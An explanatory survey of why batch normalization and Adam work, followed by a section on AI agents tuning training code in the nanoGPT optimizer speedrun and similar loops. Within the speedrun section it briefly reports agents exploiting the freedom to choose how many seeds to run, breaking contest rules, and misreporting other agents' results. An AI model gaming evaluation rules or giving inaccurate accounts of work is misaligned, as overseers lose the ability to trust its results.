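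Teaching texts differ in how they explain batch normalization. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the shift and smoothness accounts complementary and considers smoothness the more directly testable. Calling them complementary gives the shift account more credit than the tests by Santurkar and colleagues support. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches that normalization resolves the problem of internal covariate shift. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) goes further and states that the layer's effectiveness at reducing the shift is "directly proportional to the batch size", though researchers have never agreed on how to measure the shift.

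### Networks without normalization

If a network trains equally well without batch normalization, researchers can check which of the proposed causes are still present. Andrew Brock and others showed in 2021 that residual networks can perform very well without it, but those networks needed a combination of carefully chosen starting weights, normalized weights and limits on gradient size to replace it.

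Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a much simpler substitute for Transformers. These usually use layer normalization, which takes the mean and variance across all the features of one token instead of across a batch, or RMSNorm, which does the same without subtracting the mean. Zhu and colleagues noticed that in trained networks, layer normalization maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. It leaves most values roughly in proportion and squashes the extreme ones. They replaced it with a function of that shape, called Dynamic Tanh or DyT, which computes no means or variances:

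DyT(x) = γ × tanh(α × x) + β

Here α is one more number that the network learns. Some of the results were:

| Model and measure | Usual normalization | With normalization | With DyT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, image accuracy | Layer | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | RMSNorm | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA 70B, training loss | RMSNorm | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| VGG19, image accuracy | Batch | 72.7% | 71.0% |
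| ResNet-50, image accuracy | Batch | 76.2% | 68.9% |

The tuning was not quite equal. For the LLaMA language models, Zhu and colleagues searched for good starting values of α and added another learned scalar. But they used learning rates that suited the normalized models. The squashing was essential in their ablation, at least at these settings. Without the tanh, ViT-B reached 61.0% before training failed.

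In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better S-shaped function and chose one they call Derf, based on the error function from statistics. It scored 82.8% on ViT-B and tied with layer normalization on a small language model, GPT-2. The ViT-B score may be inflated, because they chose Derf partly for doing best on that test, but Derf also beat normalization on speech and DNA data that played no part in the search. In all ten models where they compared final training loss, Derf's was slightly higher than normalization's, so its advantage is in how well the models handle new data.

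These results weaken the case that any one of the proposed causes is necessary. DyT handles each value separately and holds no mean or variance fixed, so a Transformer can evidently train well without steady distributions. DyT also does not separate the length of the weights from their direction, since doubling a layer's weights changes the output of the tanh. The results do not rule out the smoothness explanation, because neither paper measured smoothness the way Santurkar and colleagues did. DyT and normalized models had very similar loss curves, which is consistent with equally smooth loss surfaces but does not show that they were equally smooth.

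The DyT result calls for caution because DyT did badly in the kind of network for which Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalization, although Zhu and colleagues did not retune those networks. DyT may also be closer to normalization than it appears. Its α closely follows one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, and *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm. Finally, different mechanisms may be enough in different architectures, in which case no single account will explain them all.

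### What the mistaken reason cost

The error did little harm to people who simply used batch normalization, and some advice that rested on the explanation was sound for other reasons. For example, the wireless tutorial recommends layer normalization for small batches, which is sound advice because a small batch gives a poor estimate of the mean and variance.

The explanation's lack of support was a problem for people who used it to design something new. Ioffe and Szegedy placed the layer before each nonlinear function because they expected a more stable distribution there. *Normalization Propagation* set out to remove the shift without using batch statistics. Designs like these may still work, but their inventors had to show that from benchmark results alone, because the explanation gave them no sound reason to expect it.

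Believing a wrong explanation can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Santurkar and colleagues tested alternative formulas that made layer inputs less steady but trained just as well. Anyone who judged new layers by how steady they kept the inputs would have rejected these formulas. The same belief can lead researchers to misread an experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that functions centered on zero could reduce internal covariate shift, and found that adding a constant to the output lowered accuracy. Because a constant stays the same throughout training, their experiment shows that centering matters but does not test the effect of shifting distributions.

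Nobody has measured how much research time went into such designs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the term a misnomer and the explanation under-specified, but adds that the explanation deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims published every year. Most of those claims concern less popular methods, so researchers are less likely to spend months testing them.

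## Adam against SGD: testing an explanation by removing the supposed cause

The MIT group tested the covariate shift explanation by adding shift to a network to see whether training suffered. Researchers can also remove a supposed cause to see whether its effect disappears. In 2023, a group at the University of British Columbia used this approach to study a long-standing puzzle about optimizers. Adam trains Transformers on text far better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler method, although SGD often does as well or better on images.

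The gap between Adam and SGD can be very large. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tuned both optimizers on a language model with 160 million weights. At the largest batch size they tested, Adam reached a perplexity of 29.4 and SGD reached 65.9 (lower is better).

### The two update rules

Let g be the gradient of the loss for one weight w, measured on one batch. SGD with momentum updates the weight like this:

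m ← β × m + g

w ← w − η × m

Adam is AdamW without the weight decay. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, its rule is:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Both rules smooth the gradient over recent steps, but only Adam divides by √v. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has one of 0.001, SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η.

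### Noise with heavy tails

A batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the whole dataset by an amount called gradient noise. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) proposed that the shape of this noise helps explain the gap between Adam and SGD. They froze two networks at their starting weights and measured the noise in each batch. For ResNet-50, an image network, the noise stayed close to its typical size. For BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words, the noise looked heavy-tailed, meaning that a few batches had far more of it than the rest.

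The proposed mechanism is plausible. An SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so a single batch with an unusually large gradient can move the weights far in a bad direction. Adam limits the size of such a step by dividing by √v.

But the measurements showed only a correlation. Training on text had heavy-tailed noise and a large gap between Adam and SGD, and training on images had neither, but the two also differ in architecture, data and the number of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues swapped architectures and data, and found that both affect the noise. That experiment did not test whether heavy-tailed noise makes SGD perform worse.

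Zhang and colleagues' clipping experiments came closer to testing whether heavy-tailed noise explains SGD's poor performance. Clipping the overall gradient removes the unusually large steps, and it sped up SGD on BERT, but a large gap to Adam remained. Clipping each weight's update separately, with a limit based on that weight's recent gradients, beat Adam. But they also showed that, without momentum, this method's step sizes can be kept within a factor of two of Adam's, so we can't tell from its success whether the benefit came from limiting outliers or from making step sizes more equal across weights. They claimed only that heavy-tailed noise is one cause of SGD's poor performance.

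### Training without the noise

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, removed the noise. Larger batches have less noise, and a batch containing all the training data (a full batch) has none. If noise causes the gap, the gap should shrink as batches grow and disappear at full batch. If the cause lies in the loss surface, which is the same at every batch size, the gap should remain. Both explanations fit everything Zhang and colleagues had measured on BERT, but their predictions differ here, and the researchers could state them before running the experiment.

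They used three language tasks and two image tasks:

| Task | Network | Smallest batch | Full batch | Steps, smallest batch | Steps, full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, next word | Small Transformer | 16 | 26,520 | 165,900 | 3,200 |
| WikiText-2, next word | Transformer-XL | 20 | 16,240 | 32,600 | 320 |
| SQuAD, question answering | DistilBERT | 32 | 87,680 | 13,705 | 60 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Small image network | 256 | 60,000 | 23,400 | 800 |
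| CIFAR-10, small images | ResNet-18 | 64 | 50,000 | 78,100 | 800 |

They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer at each batch size and ran three seeds. On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and SGD was at least as large at full batch as with small batches. On Penn Treebank, Adam did better at full batch than with small batches, and SGD did worse.

The last two columns of the table show that full-batch runs took far fewer steps, so SGD might just have needed more of them. The researchers also compared runs after similar numbers of steps, about 3,200 to 3,320 on Penn Treebank at every batch size. The gap between Adam and SGD still grew with batch size. SGD's progress per step was about the same at most batch sizes, while Adam's increased as the noise fell. The trends also held without dropout, the other source of randomness in the Transformers.

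This result counts heavily against noise as the main cause, because the gap moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. The evidence is limited, though, because a run of 60 or 320 steps covers only the beginning of training and the learning rate stayed constant. On CIFAR-10, SGD gained as much from larger batches as Adam did, perhaps because ResNet-18 uses batch normalization. Heavy-tailed noise may still affect training with small batches. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) treats the good performance of Adam-like methods under such noise as largely unexplained. That is a separate question, since Adam could handle such noise well even if its lead over SGD has another cause.

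### Sign descent

Noise did not explain the gap, so Kunstner and colleagues looked for the simplest method that shares Adam's advantage. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, Adam's step becomes η × g / √(g²), which is η times the sign of g. This method, called sign descent, moves every weight the same distance and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down.

With momentum and a full batch, sign descent closed most of the gap and even beat Adam on some tasks. Normalized gradient descent, which fixes the step's overall length but keeps its direction, helped less. Much of Adam's advantage therefore seems to come from making the steps for different weights more equal in size. With small batches, sign descent could be worse than SGD, so Adam's running averages help there.

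### Rare words

Sign descent suggests how Adam gains its lead, but not why language data slows SGD down. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues proposed in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that the cause is rare words. In most texts, the k-th most common word appears about 1/k as often as the most common one, so each rare word is a tiny part of the text, but together they make up a large part of it. When the group trained GPT-2 and tracked common and rare words separately, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency.

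A simplified model shows why. Suppose each word k has one weight wₖ and adds πₖ × ½wₖ² to the total loss, where πₖ is the word's frequency. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies wₖ by (1 − η × πₖ). If η is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common word, that word's weight reaches its optimum, zero, in one step. The weight of a word 1,000 times rarer is still at 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. A much larger η would make the common word's weight overshoot and diverge. Sign descent avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't depend on the word's frequency.

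To test whether class imbalance could cause the gap between Adam and gradient descent, they added imbalance to an image task. They kept the ten MNIST digit classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing images and drawing a barcode in the corner. Rare classes then made up half the data. On ordinary MNIST, both optimizers drove the loss to zero. On the altered version, Adam learned both halves, while gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. A subset of ImageNet with class frequencies like those of words also produced a gap, but a uniform subset of similar size did not. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's results, as the explanation predicts.

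These experiments show that imbalance can produce the gap without text or a Transformer. They don't show how much of the gap in real language models it explains, and Kunstner and colleagues did not claim that it was the only cause. They also found that gradient descent could learn an imbalanced dataset quickly if the examples had almost nothing in common. Two later theoretical papers assume imbalance in their models, so their results can't measure its share of the gap in real language models either. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) analyzes a minimal model with heavy-tailed imbalance. In a toy model in *Softsign* (2026), sign-based updates help more as word frequencies become more uneven.

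### SGD with small batches

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD works. They trained their 160-million-weight model on 1.3 billion tokens at three batch sizes, with these perplexities:

| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

SGD nearly matched Adam at the smallest batch size, where the noise was greatest. Like the full-batch result, this is the opposite of what the noise explanation predicts. Srećković and colleagues offer a reason based on sign descent. If a weight's true gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise from one example, a single example gives the right sign 54% of the time, but a batch of 100 gives it 84% of the time. Larger batches therefore make each sign-based step more useful, while SGD's average step stays the same.

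The results are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the rare-word explanation. Word frequencies are just as uneven in small batches as in large ones, yet SGD fell especially far behind on rare words only with large batches. This may be because batches of 64 allow 16 times as many steps as batches of 1,024 for the same amount of text, and in the simplified model above, rare words mainly need more steps. In other runs, SGD caught up at larger batch sizes when it trained for long enough.

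These results conflict with the 2023 study on one point. Its smallest batches on Penn Treebank held only 560 tokens, compared with about 33,000 in the first row of the table, yet SGD still did much worse than Adam. Tuning is a likely reason. The 2023 study used a constant learning rate and a momentum of either 0 or 0.9, whereas Srećković and colleagues varied the learning rate during training and found that SGD did best with a momentum of 0.98 at the 33,000-token batch size. Better tuning might have narrowed the small-batch gap in 2023, but the noise explanation would still fail, because the gap would then widen even more as the noise disappeared.

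*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) reports that SGD without momentum, using one sequence per batch, matched AdamW using batches of 512 on a model with 1.3 billion weights. But the researchers tried four learning rates for SGD and used GPT-3's settings for AdamW. On a smaller model, where they tuned the learning rate of every optimizer, SGD was slightly worse.

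Unequal tuning may also explain why SGD overtook Adam in the largest run by Srećković and colleagues, which trained a model with a billion weights on batches of 16 sequences. They kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95. Marek and colleagues found that β₂ should rise as batches shrink, to about 0.9999 for a single sequence, so that the running average covers the same amount of text. The evidence that SGD comes close to Adam with small batches is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outperforms Adam.

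### Removing the rare words

The barcode experiment added imbalance to balanced data. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the noise explanation) instead removed imbalance by training a GPT-style model on human DNA, with a vocabulary of only five symbols, almost all about equally common. SGD still trailed Adam by about 11%, so the gap does not require rare words.

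Imbalance is not always enough to cause a gap, either. ImageNet-21K has very uneven classes, but a vision Transformer trained on it reached a loss about 12% lower with SGD than with Adam. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2024 test on imbalanced ImageNet with a vision Transformer. The gap fell from 0.183 to 0.012 after they modernized the network and clipped its gradients. They made those changes together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

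In another experiment, they changed a ResNet-50 step by step into something closer to a modern image network:

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| With layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| And a smoother activation function (GELU) | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| And depthwise convolutions | 6.071 | 6.791 |

Adam's loss hardly changed between the first and last rows, while SGD's rose by almost 1.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from an SGD advantage to an Adam advantage. In this sequence, the shift happened because the new architecture was worse for SGD, the kind of effect Rahimi and Recht had warned about.

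In most of the group's experiments, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, and the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on the data and the network. But Adam did better at every batch size on DNA, and SGD did better with ResNet-50 even at a batch size of 65,536. These findings limit where the rare-word explanation applies, but they do not contradict the 2024 experiments, which showed only that imbalance can slow SGD.

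### Larger steps for SGD

*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the gap to SGD's small steps. Gradients are tiny in large-batch training, and Adam compensates by dividing by √v. On a model with 130 million weights, this gave Adam an effective learning rate of roughly 100 to 10,000 for most of training, while SGD diverged at learning rates above 0.5. Glentis and colleagues blamed the divergence on sudden gradient spikes and on very uneven gradients across words in the output layer.

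Clipping aimed at those two problems let the researchers raise SGD's learning rate to between 100 and 300. On a model with 7 billion weights and batches of a million tokens, SGD's validation loss went from more than 50% higher than Adam's to about 2.3% higher. This is strong evidence that the two problems cause most of the gap in that setting. It doesn't distinguish this explanation from the rare-word one, because clipping that targets uneven gradients between words should also reduce the effect of word frequency.

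SGD may not need such help in reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards. Plain SGD roughly matched AdamW in mathematics and beat it in coding. The values of √v varied about 22 times less across weights than in supervised fine-tuning, so dividing by √v changed the relative step sizes less.

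## The nanoGPT optimizer speedrun: AI agents changing training code under a statistical rule

In the optimizer studies discussed so far, people chose which changes to test. AI agents now search for changes too, and some of the fullest public accounts of their searches come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest Keller Jordan created for training a small GPT-style language model as efficiently as possible. A result must meet a statistical rule to count, so an accepted record is good evidence that the recipe produces a gain. It is much weaker evidence about which part of the recipe caused the gain, because an agent may have tried thousands of edits on noisy runs before finding that recipe.

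### The fewest steps to a loss of 3.28

The contest began as a race to cut training time. According to METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The Muon optimizer came out of this race. Contestants may change the architecture and the low-level code as well as the optimizer, so the time can fall for many unrelated reasons. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how it fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in October 2026, when Brunborg gave the model retrieved hints based on short sequences of tokens.

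A newer track focuses on the optimizer. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights. They may change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and related hyperparameters, but not the architecture or the data. The score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text. Running time doesn't count, so a method isn't penalized for doubling the computation in each step.

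In August 2026, the lowest step count claimed by a human contestant was 2,600, in a submission that was still open for review. That still appears to be the lowest human claim.

METR points out that a leaderboard shows only the ideas that worked. The AI company Prime Intellect has filled much of that gap by publishing the logs of two large experiments with agents on the optimizer track. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers about 10,000 training runs by two agents in the spring. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, covers 153 agent runs by 18 models. Each agent run lasted up to about eight days and contained many training runs.

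### Seed noise and the best of many tries

A contestant could reach the target loss of 3.28 by luck. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, therefore require enough runs to show at a significance level of 0.01 that the average loss is at or below the target. Prime Intellect's August study used a stricter version of this rule. A program that the agents could not edit ran each claimed recipe on eight fixed seeds and accepted the claim if the average loss was below 3.27859. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because models in earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose it.

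Prime Intellect says the margin of 0.00141 makes passing on luck alone roughly a one-in-a-thousand event. The size of the seed noise follows from that. A normally distributed average falls 3.09 standard errors below its true value about once in a thousand times, so:

standard error of an eight-run average = 0.00141 / 3.09 = 0.00046

standard deviation of a single run = 0.00046 × √8 = 0.0013

Measurements on the wall-clock track agree with this. *modded nanoGPT WR (2026)* reports spreads of 0.00145 and 0.00093 for two recipes, each run ten times.

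These numbers look tiny, but so are the improvements that agents look for. The luckiest of 100 useless changes scores on average about 2.5 standard errors below its true loss, which gives the following illusions of progress:

| Seeds per change | Standard error | Apparent gain of the best of 100 useless changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.00075 | 0.0019 |
| 8 | 0.00046 | 0.0012 |

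In *modded nanoGPT WR*, cutting a run from 1,440 steps to 1,410 raised the average loss by 0.00375, or 0.000125 per step. At that rate, a loss that is 0.0033 lower by luck looks like a saving of about 26 steps. Recipes on the optimizer track run for about twice as long, and late steps in a longer run usually lower the loss by less, so the same luck probably looks like a larger saving there.

Screening on one seed and confirming on eight removes most of this selection effect, provided the confirmation seeds are new. If the screening seed is one of the eight, an eighth of its lucky deviation remains in the average. The harder problem is that an agent can submit many claims. A single recipe with a true average of exactly 3.28 has a one in a thousand chance of passing. If an agent submitted 100 such recipes with independent results, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or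 about 10%. For 1,000 recipes, it is 63%.

Similar recipes tend to do well or badly together on the same eight seeds, so their results are not independent. This leaves fewer separate chances to pass by luck, but if the seeds happen to suit one family of recipes, every later member of that family benefits, and repeating the test on those seeds cannot reveal the advantage. Agents also keep lowering the number of steps until a recipe barely passes, where a little luck matters most. Eight seeds that nobody had used during the search would give a fairer final test.

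Xavier Bouthillier and others showed in 2021 that data sampling and hyperparameter choice, as well as seeds, markedly affect benchmark results. The speedrun also evaluates every recipe on the same held-out text, so a very long search could produce recipes that overfit to that text.

The largest results are far too big to be seed noise: the best agent in August saved 564 steps. The individual changes inside such a recipe are more doubtful, because many of them save only a few steps each.

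### Two agents and ten thousand runs

The agents in the spring experiment were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They worked for two weeks on idle computers, used about 14,000 GPU-hours, and could read the contest's public submissions. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or fixating on one method.

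There were four sessions. The run counts below come from the data release, Prime Intellect's *experiments autonomous speedrunning*.

| Session | Claude Code, runs | Claude Code, best steps | Codex, runs | Codex, best steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | 3,100 | 2,165 | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | 81 | No improvement | 254 | No improvement |
| Second | 459 | 3,040 | 2,729 | 3,037 |
| Third | 1,059 | 2,930 | 3,076 | 2,950 |

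Both agents beat the human record at the time, which was 2,990 steps. Codex made nearly four times as many runs as Claude Code, but its final result took 20 more steps, so the number of experiments clearly did not limit it.

Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and at combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. In the session that required original ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. That session accounts for only 335 of the 10,428 runs, so it is weak evidence about what longer efforts would have found. The winning recipes are stronger evidence that the agents relied on human work, because both used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted publicly. Claude Code found it only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and the restarted agent downloaded the latest submissions.

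Some ideas also failed for reasons unrelated to their merit. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they sometimes tuned its special settings without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect cites SOAP as a promising direction that may have been abandoned for this reason in the first session. By the third session, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the network. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had decayed, even though Wen and colleagues found that loss curves often cross during the decay.

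The agents' accounts of their own work needed checking too. Claude Code wrongly said that, in the session for new ideas, Codex had never repeated a result with several seeds, and it corrected itself only when challenged. A monitoring agent built on Claude gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had an eligible run at 2,949. The monitoring agent had left that run out because Codex had not yet committed it to the shared repository, though it counted uncommitted runs by Claude.

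### Eighteen models without the internet

For the August study, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access, partly because it suspected that agents had relied too heavily on public submissions. Each agent received the baseline training code and was told that a better method existed. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. These are some of the results listed in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

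| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's agent software | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, with its developer's software | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human claim, or 564 of 690 steps. This may slightly understate its performance, because the human claim has not undergone Prime Intellect's test. If that test added 40 steps to the claim, as it did to the baseline, the share would be 87%.

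GPT-5.5 did worse in August than in the spring, when it used the same Codex software. It needed 3,234 steps, up from 2,950. The August run was also much shorter and had no human help, so the lack of internet access doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the size of the difference fits Prime Intellect's earlier view that much of what the agents combined came from public submissions. Without those submissions, no agent in August produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training.

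The comparison between models also has a selection effect. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. If results are roughly normal, that implies a standard deviation of 48 steps, and the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than the model's average. Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 after 24 hours is therefore too small to rank them, but the 224-step gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is large enough. Kimi K3 did 44 steps better with Prime Intellect's software, which is too small a difference to show that the software helped.

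Prime Intellect attributes the differences between models mainly to how they ran experiments, since nearly all of them came up with similar ideas. Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization method because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models went from one seed to three when a change was borderline, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

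The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs cluster near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss a little, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents began comparing recipes on a shared seed to cancel out most of the seed's effect on the loss.

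That is a reasonable shortcut for small edits. But rerunning one recipe measures only the variation that the hardware adds, and two recipes may respond differently to the same seed. The more an edit changes the course of training, the less random variation the two runs share. An agent can check this by running both recipes on several seeds and measuring how much the difference between their results varies.

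### Removing parts and retrying failures

A recipe built one successful change at a time can accumulate parts that no longer help. After the spring sessions, Prime Intellect had the main recipes pruned by leave-one-out ablation. The most thorough round was on Claude Code's final recipe, where Prime Intellect reports that removing harmful components saved about 20 steps, or about a third of the recipe's 60-step lead over the human record.

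The 20 steps may not all come from the removals, because the agent also retuned some hyperparameters during the round. Separating the two effects would require a run that keeps the removed parts but uses the new hyperparameters. Either way, the pruned recipe was simpler and faster. It ran without Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, two variants of Muon that Codex's recipe still used.

Prime Intellect observed that the spring agents, when left to themselves, tended to add components, seldom tried removing old ones and had a poor grasp of how components interact. Pruning took up about 5% of all runs.

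One reason to postpone pruning is that it takes many runs. At 0.000125 of loss per step, a component that saves five steps lowers the loss by about 0.0006. An agent needs about 35 runs with the component and 35 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. Eight runs of each would reliably detect only components that save considerably more steps, and a component that appears useless after one run of each may still save five. A leave-one-out round on a recipe with ten small components can therefore require hundreds of runs.

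In August, without being told to, the stronger agents repeated the ablations on the combined recipe after each merge and dropped whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization method had made them redundant. Its earlier finding that the mechanisms helped was correct for the old recipe but no longer held for the new one.

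The same reasoning applies to failures. Opus 5 retuned the optimizer setting β₂ after changing other parts of its recipe, and the new value gave it a record. When Fable 5 stopped finding gains from single changes, it tried pairs of changes that made the recipe worse on their own but improved it together. A late retest of one idea saved 31 steps. Leave-one-out ablation cannot find such pairs because it only tests parts already in the recipe.

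Every retry gives a useless change another chance to look good. Retesting 100 old failures on one seed produces the same illusory gain of 0.0033 as trying 100 new ideas. The eight-seed test reduces the risk of accepting a useless change, but a retried idea still needs as much confirmation as a new one.

Some agents also tested the reasons behind their changes before spending more time on training. Muon is meant to give all directions in an update equal strength, but its usual approximation leaves the strengths between about 0.68 and 1.13. If Muon works because of this equality, a more exact approximation might work better. Kimi K3 found one that kept the strengths between 0.984 and 0.996 in the number format used for training, but the final loss rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895 with this approximation.

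Prime Intellect's claim that this run rejected near-perfect equality is too strong, because there appears to have been only one run of each version. The difference between two runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, so a gap of 0.0021 is unremarkable. GPT-5.6 Sol tried a similar refinement, and the loss also rose, by 0.0028. These results give no reason to expect more exact equality to help, but they do not establish that it hurts.

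A second example shows how easily a faulty test can discredit a method. Kimi K3's first attempt at SOAP ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. The agent reproduced the problem on a small artificial task and found that one of SOAP's running averages became invalid whenever the method changed its coordinate system. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.57, but the agent still rejected SOAP. Since Wen and colleagues found that a tuned SOAP beats AdamW, the 3.57 loss more likely reflects poor settings or another bug than a weakness in the method.

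### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many agent systems have no eight-seed test. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent edits the training code, runs it briefly and keeps the edit if the validation metric improves. The agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports that these improvements together cut from 2.02 hours to 1.80 the time needed to train nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot project, to the level of GPT-2.

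The agent's changes were ordinary. It found a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and a set of weights with no regularization. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent widened an attention window that had been set too narrowly and adjusted AdamW's averages, the weight decay schedule and the starting weights. Several of these changes fixed flaws in the baseline, which makes the gain plausible but also suggests that people had not tuned the baseline well.

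Such a loop would accept some edits even if none had any effect. Suppose each edit gets one run, and the loop accepts it if it beats the best score so far. After k edits there are k + 1 scores, including the baseline's, and each is equally likely to be the best. The k-th edit therefore sets a new best with probability 1/(k + 1). Adding these probabilities gives, on average, about four accepted edits in the first 100 and about six in the first 700.

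Real improvements can increase the number of useless edits that get accepted. Each improvement sets a new best score that may owe little to luck, and a useless edit can beat such a score by chance more easily than a score that hundreds of attempts have failed to beat. So the 11% reduction is evidence that the edits helped as a group, but a list of 20 edits that each improved the metric once probably includes some that did nothing.

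*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) lets us examine such a list edit by edit. In the study, one agent redesigned an unusual image network over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The network used attention between channels (the separate features it computes for an image) but was not allowed any between positions. The agent changed one thing at a time and kept each change only if accuracy rose. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 69.67% to 96.59%.

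Safdar and Saadeldin divide this gain among the accepted changes. They attribute 21.41 points, or 79.5% of the total, to the first change, which added a small feedforward network to each attention block. They attribute 2.58 points to changes in the training settings and the remaining 2.93 to everything else. The shares would add up to the total gain for any sequence of accepted changes, because each share is the difference between one accepted score and the next.

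Each component's share of the gain depends on the order in which the agent added them. After 14 more accepted changes, the agent tried the network without the feedforward parts, and accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, or 4% of the gain. The later components had evidently made much of the feedforward parts' contribution redundant. The experiment's name in the log, "Deep pure CA" (for channel attention), suggests that the agent also added layers to compensate, so the drop may not measure the removal alone. Even so, a reader who saw only the 79.5% would badly misjudge how much accuracy the finished network would lose without the feedforward parts.

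The final network was also larger than the starting one, with 5.81 million weights compared with 1.72 million, so some of the gain credited to particular components may come from the extra weights. A plain network of the larger size would have been a useful control.

The smallest gains are too small to interpret. One change, a learned scaling of each layer's output, was accepted for a gain of 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which is one image in the 10,000-image test set. Six of the 23 changes accepted on CIFAR-10 gained five images or fewer. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted change with new seeds, and this evidence gives no more reason to accept those six than to reject them.

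Unlike the spring speedrun agents, this agent proposed an ablation after nearly every success, without being asked, to isolate what the new component contributed. But the rule of keeping only immediate improvements prevented it from combining two changes that had failed separately, which is how Fable 5 made progress when single changes stopped helping. Safdar and Saadeldin blame the agent's cautious, step-by-step search mainly on that rule, though they could not test this with only one agent and one problem.

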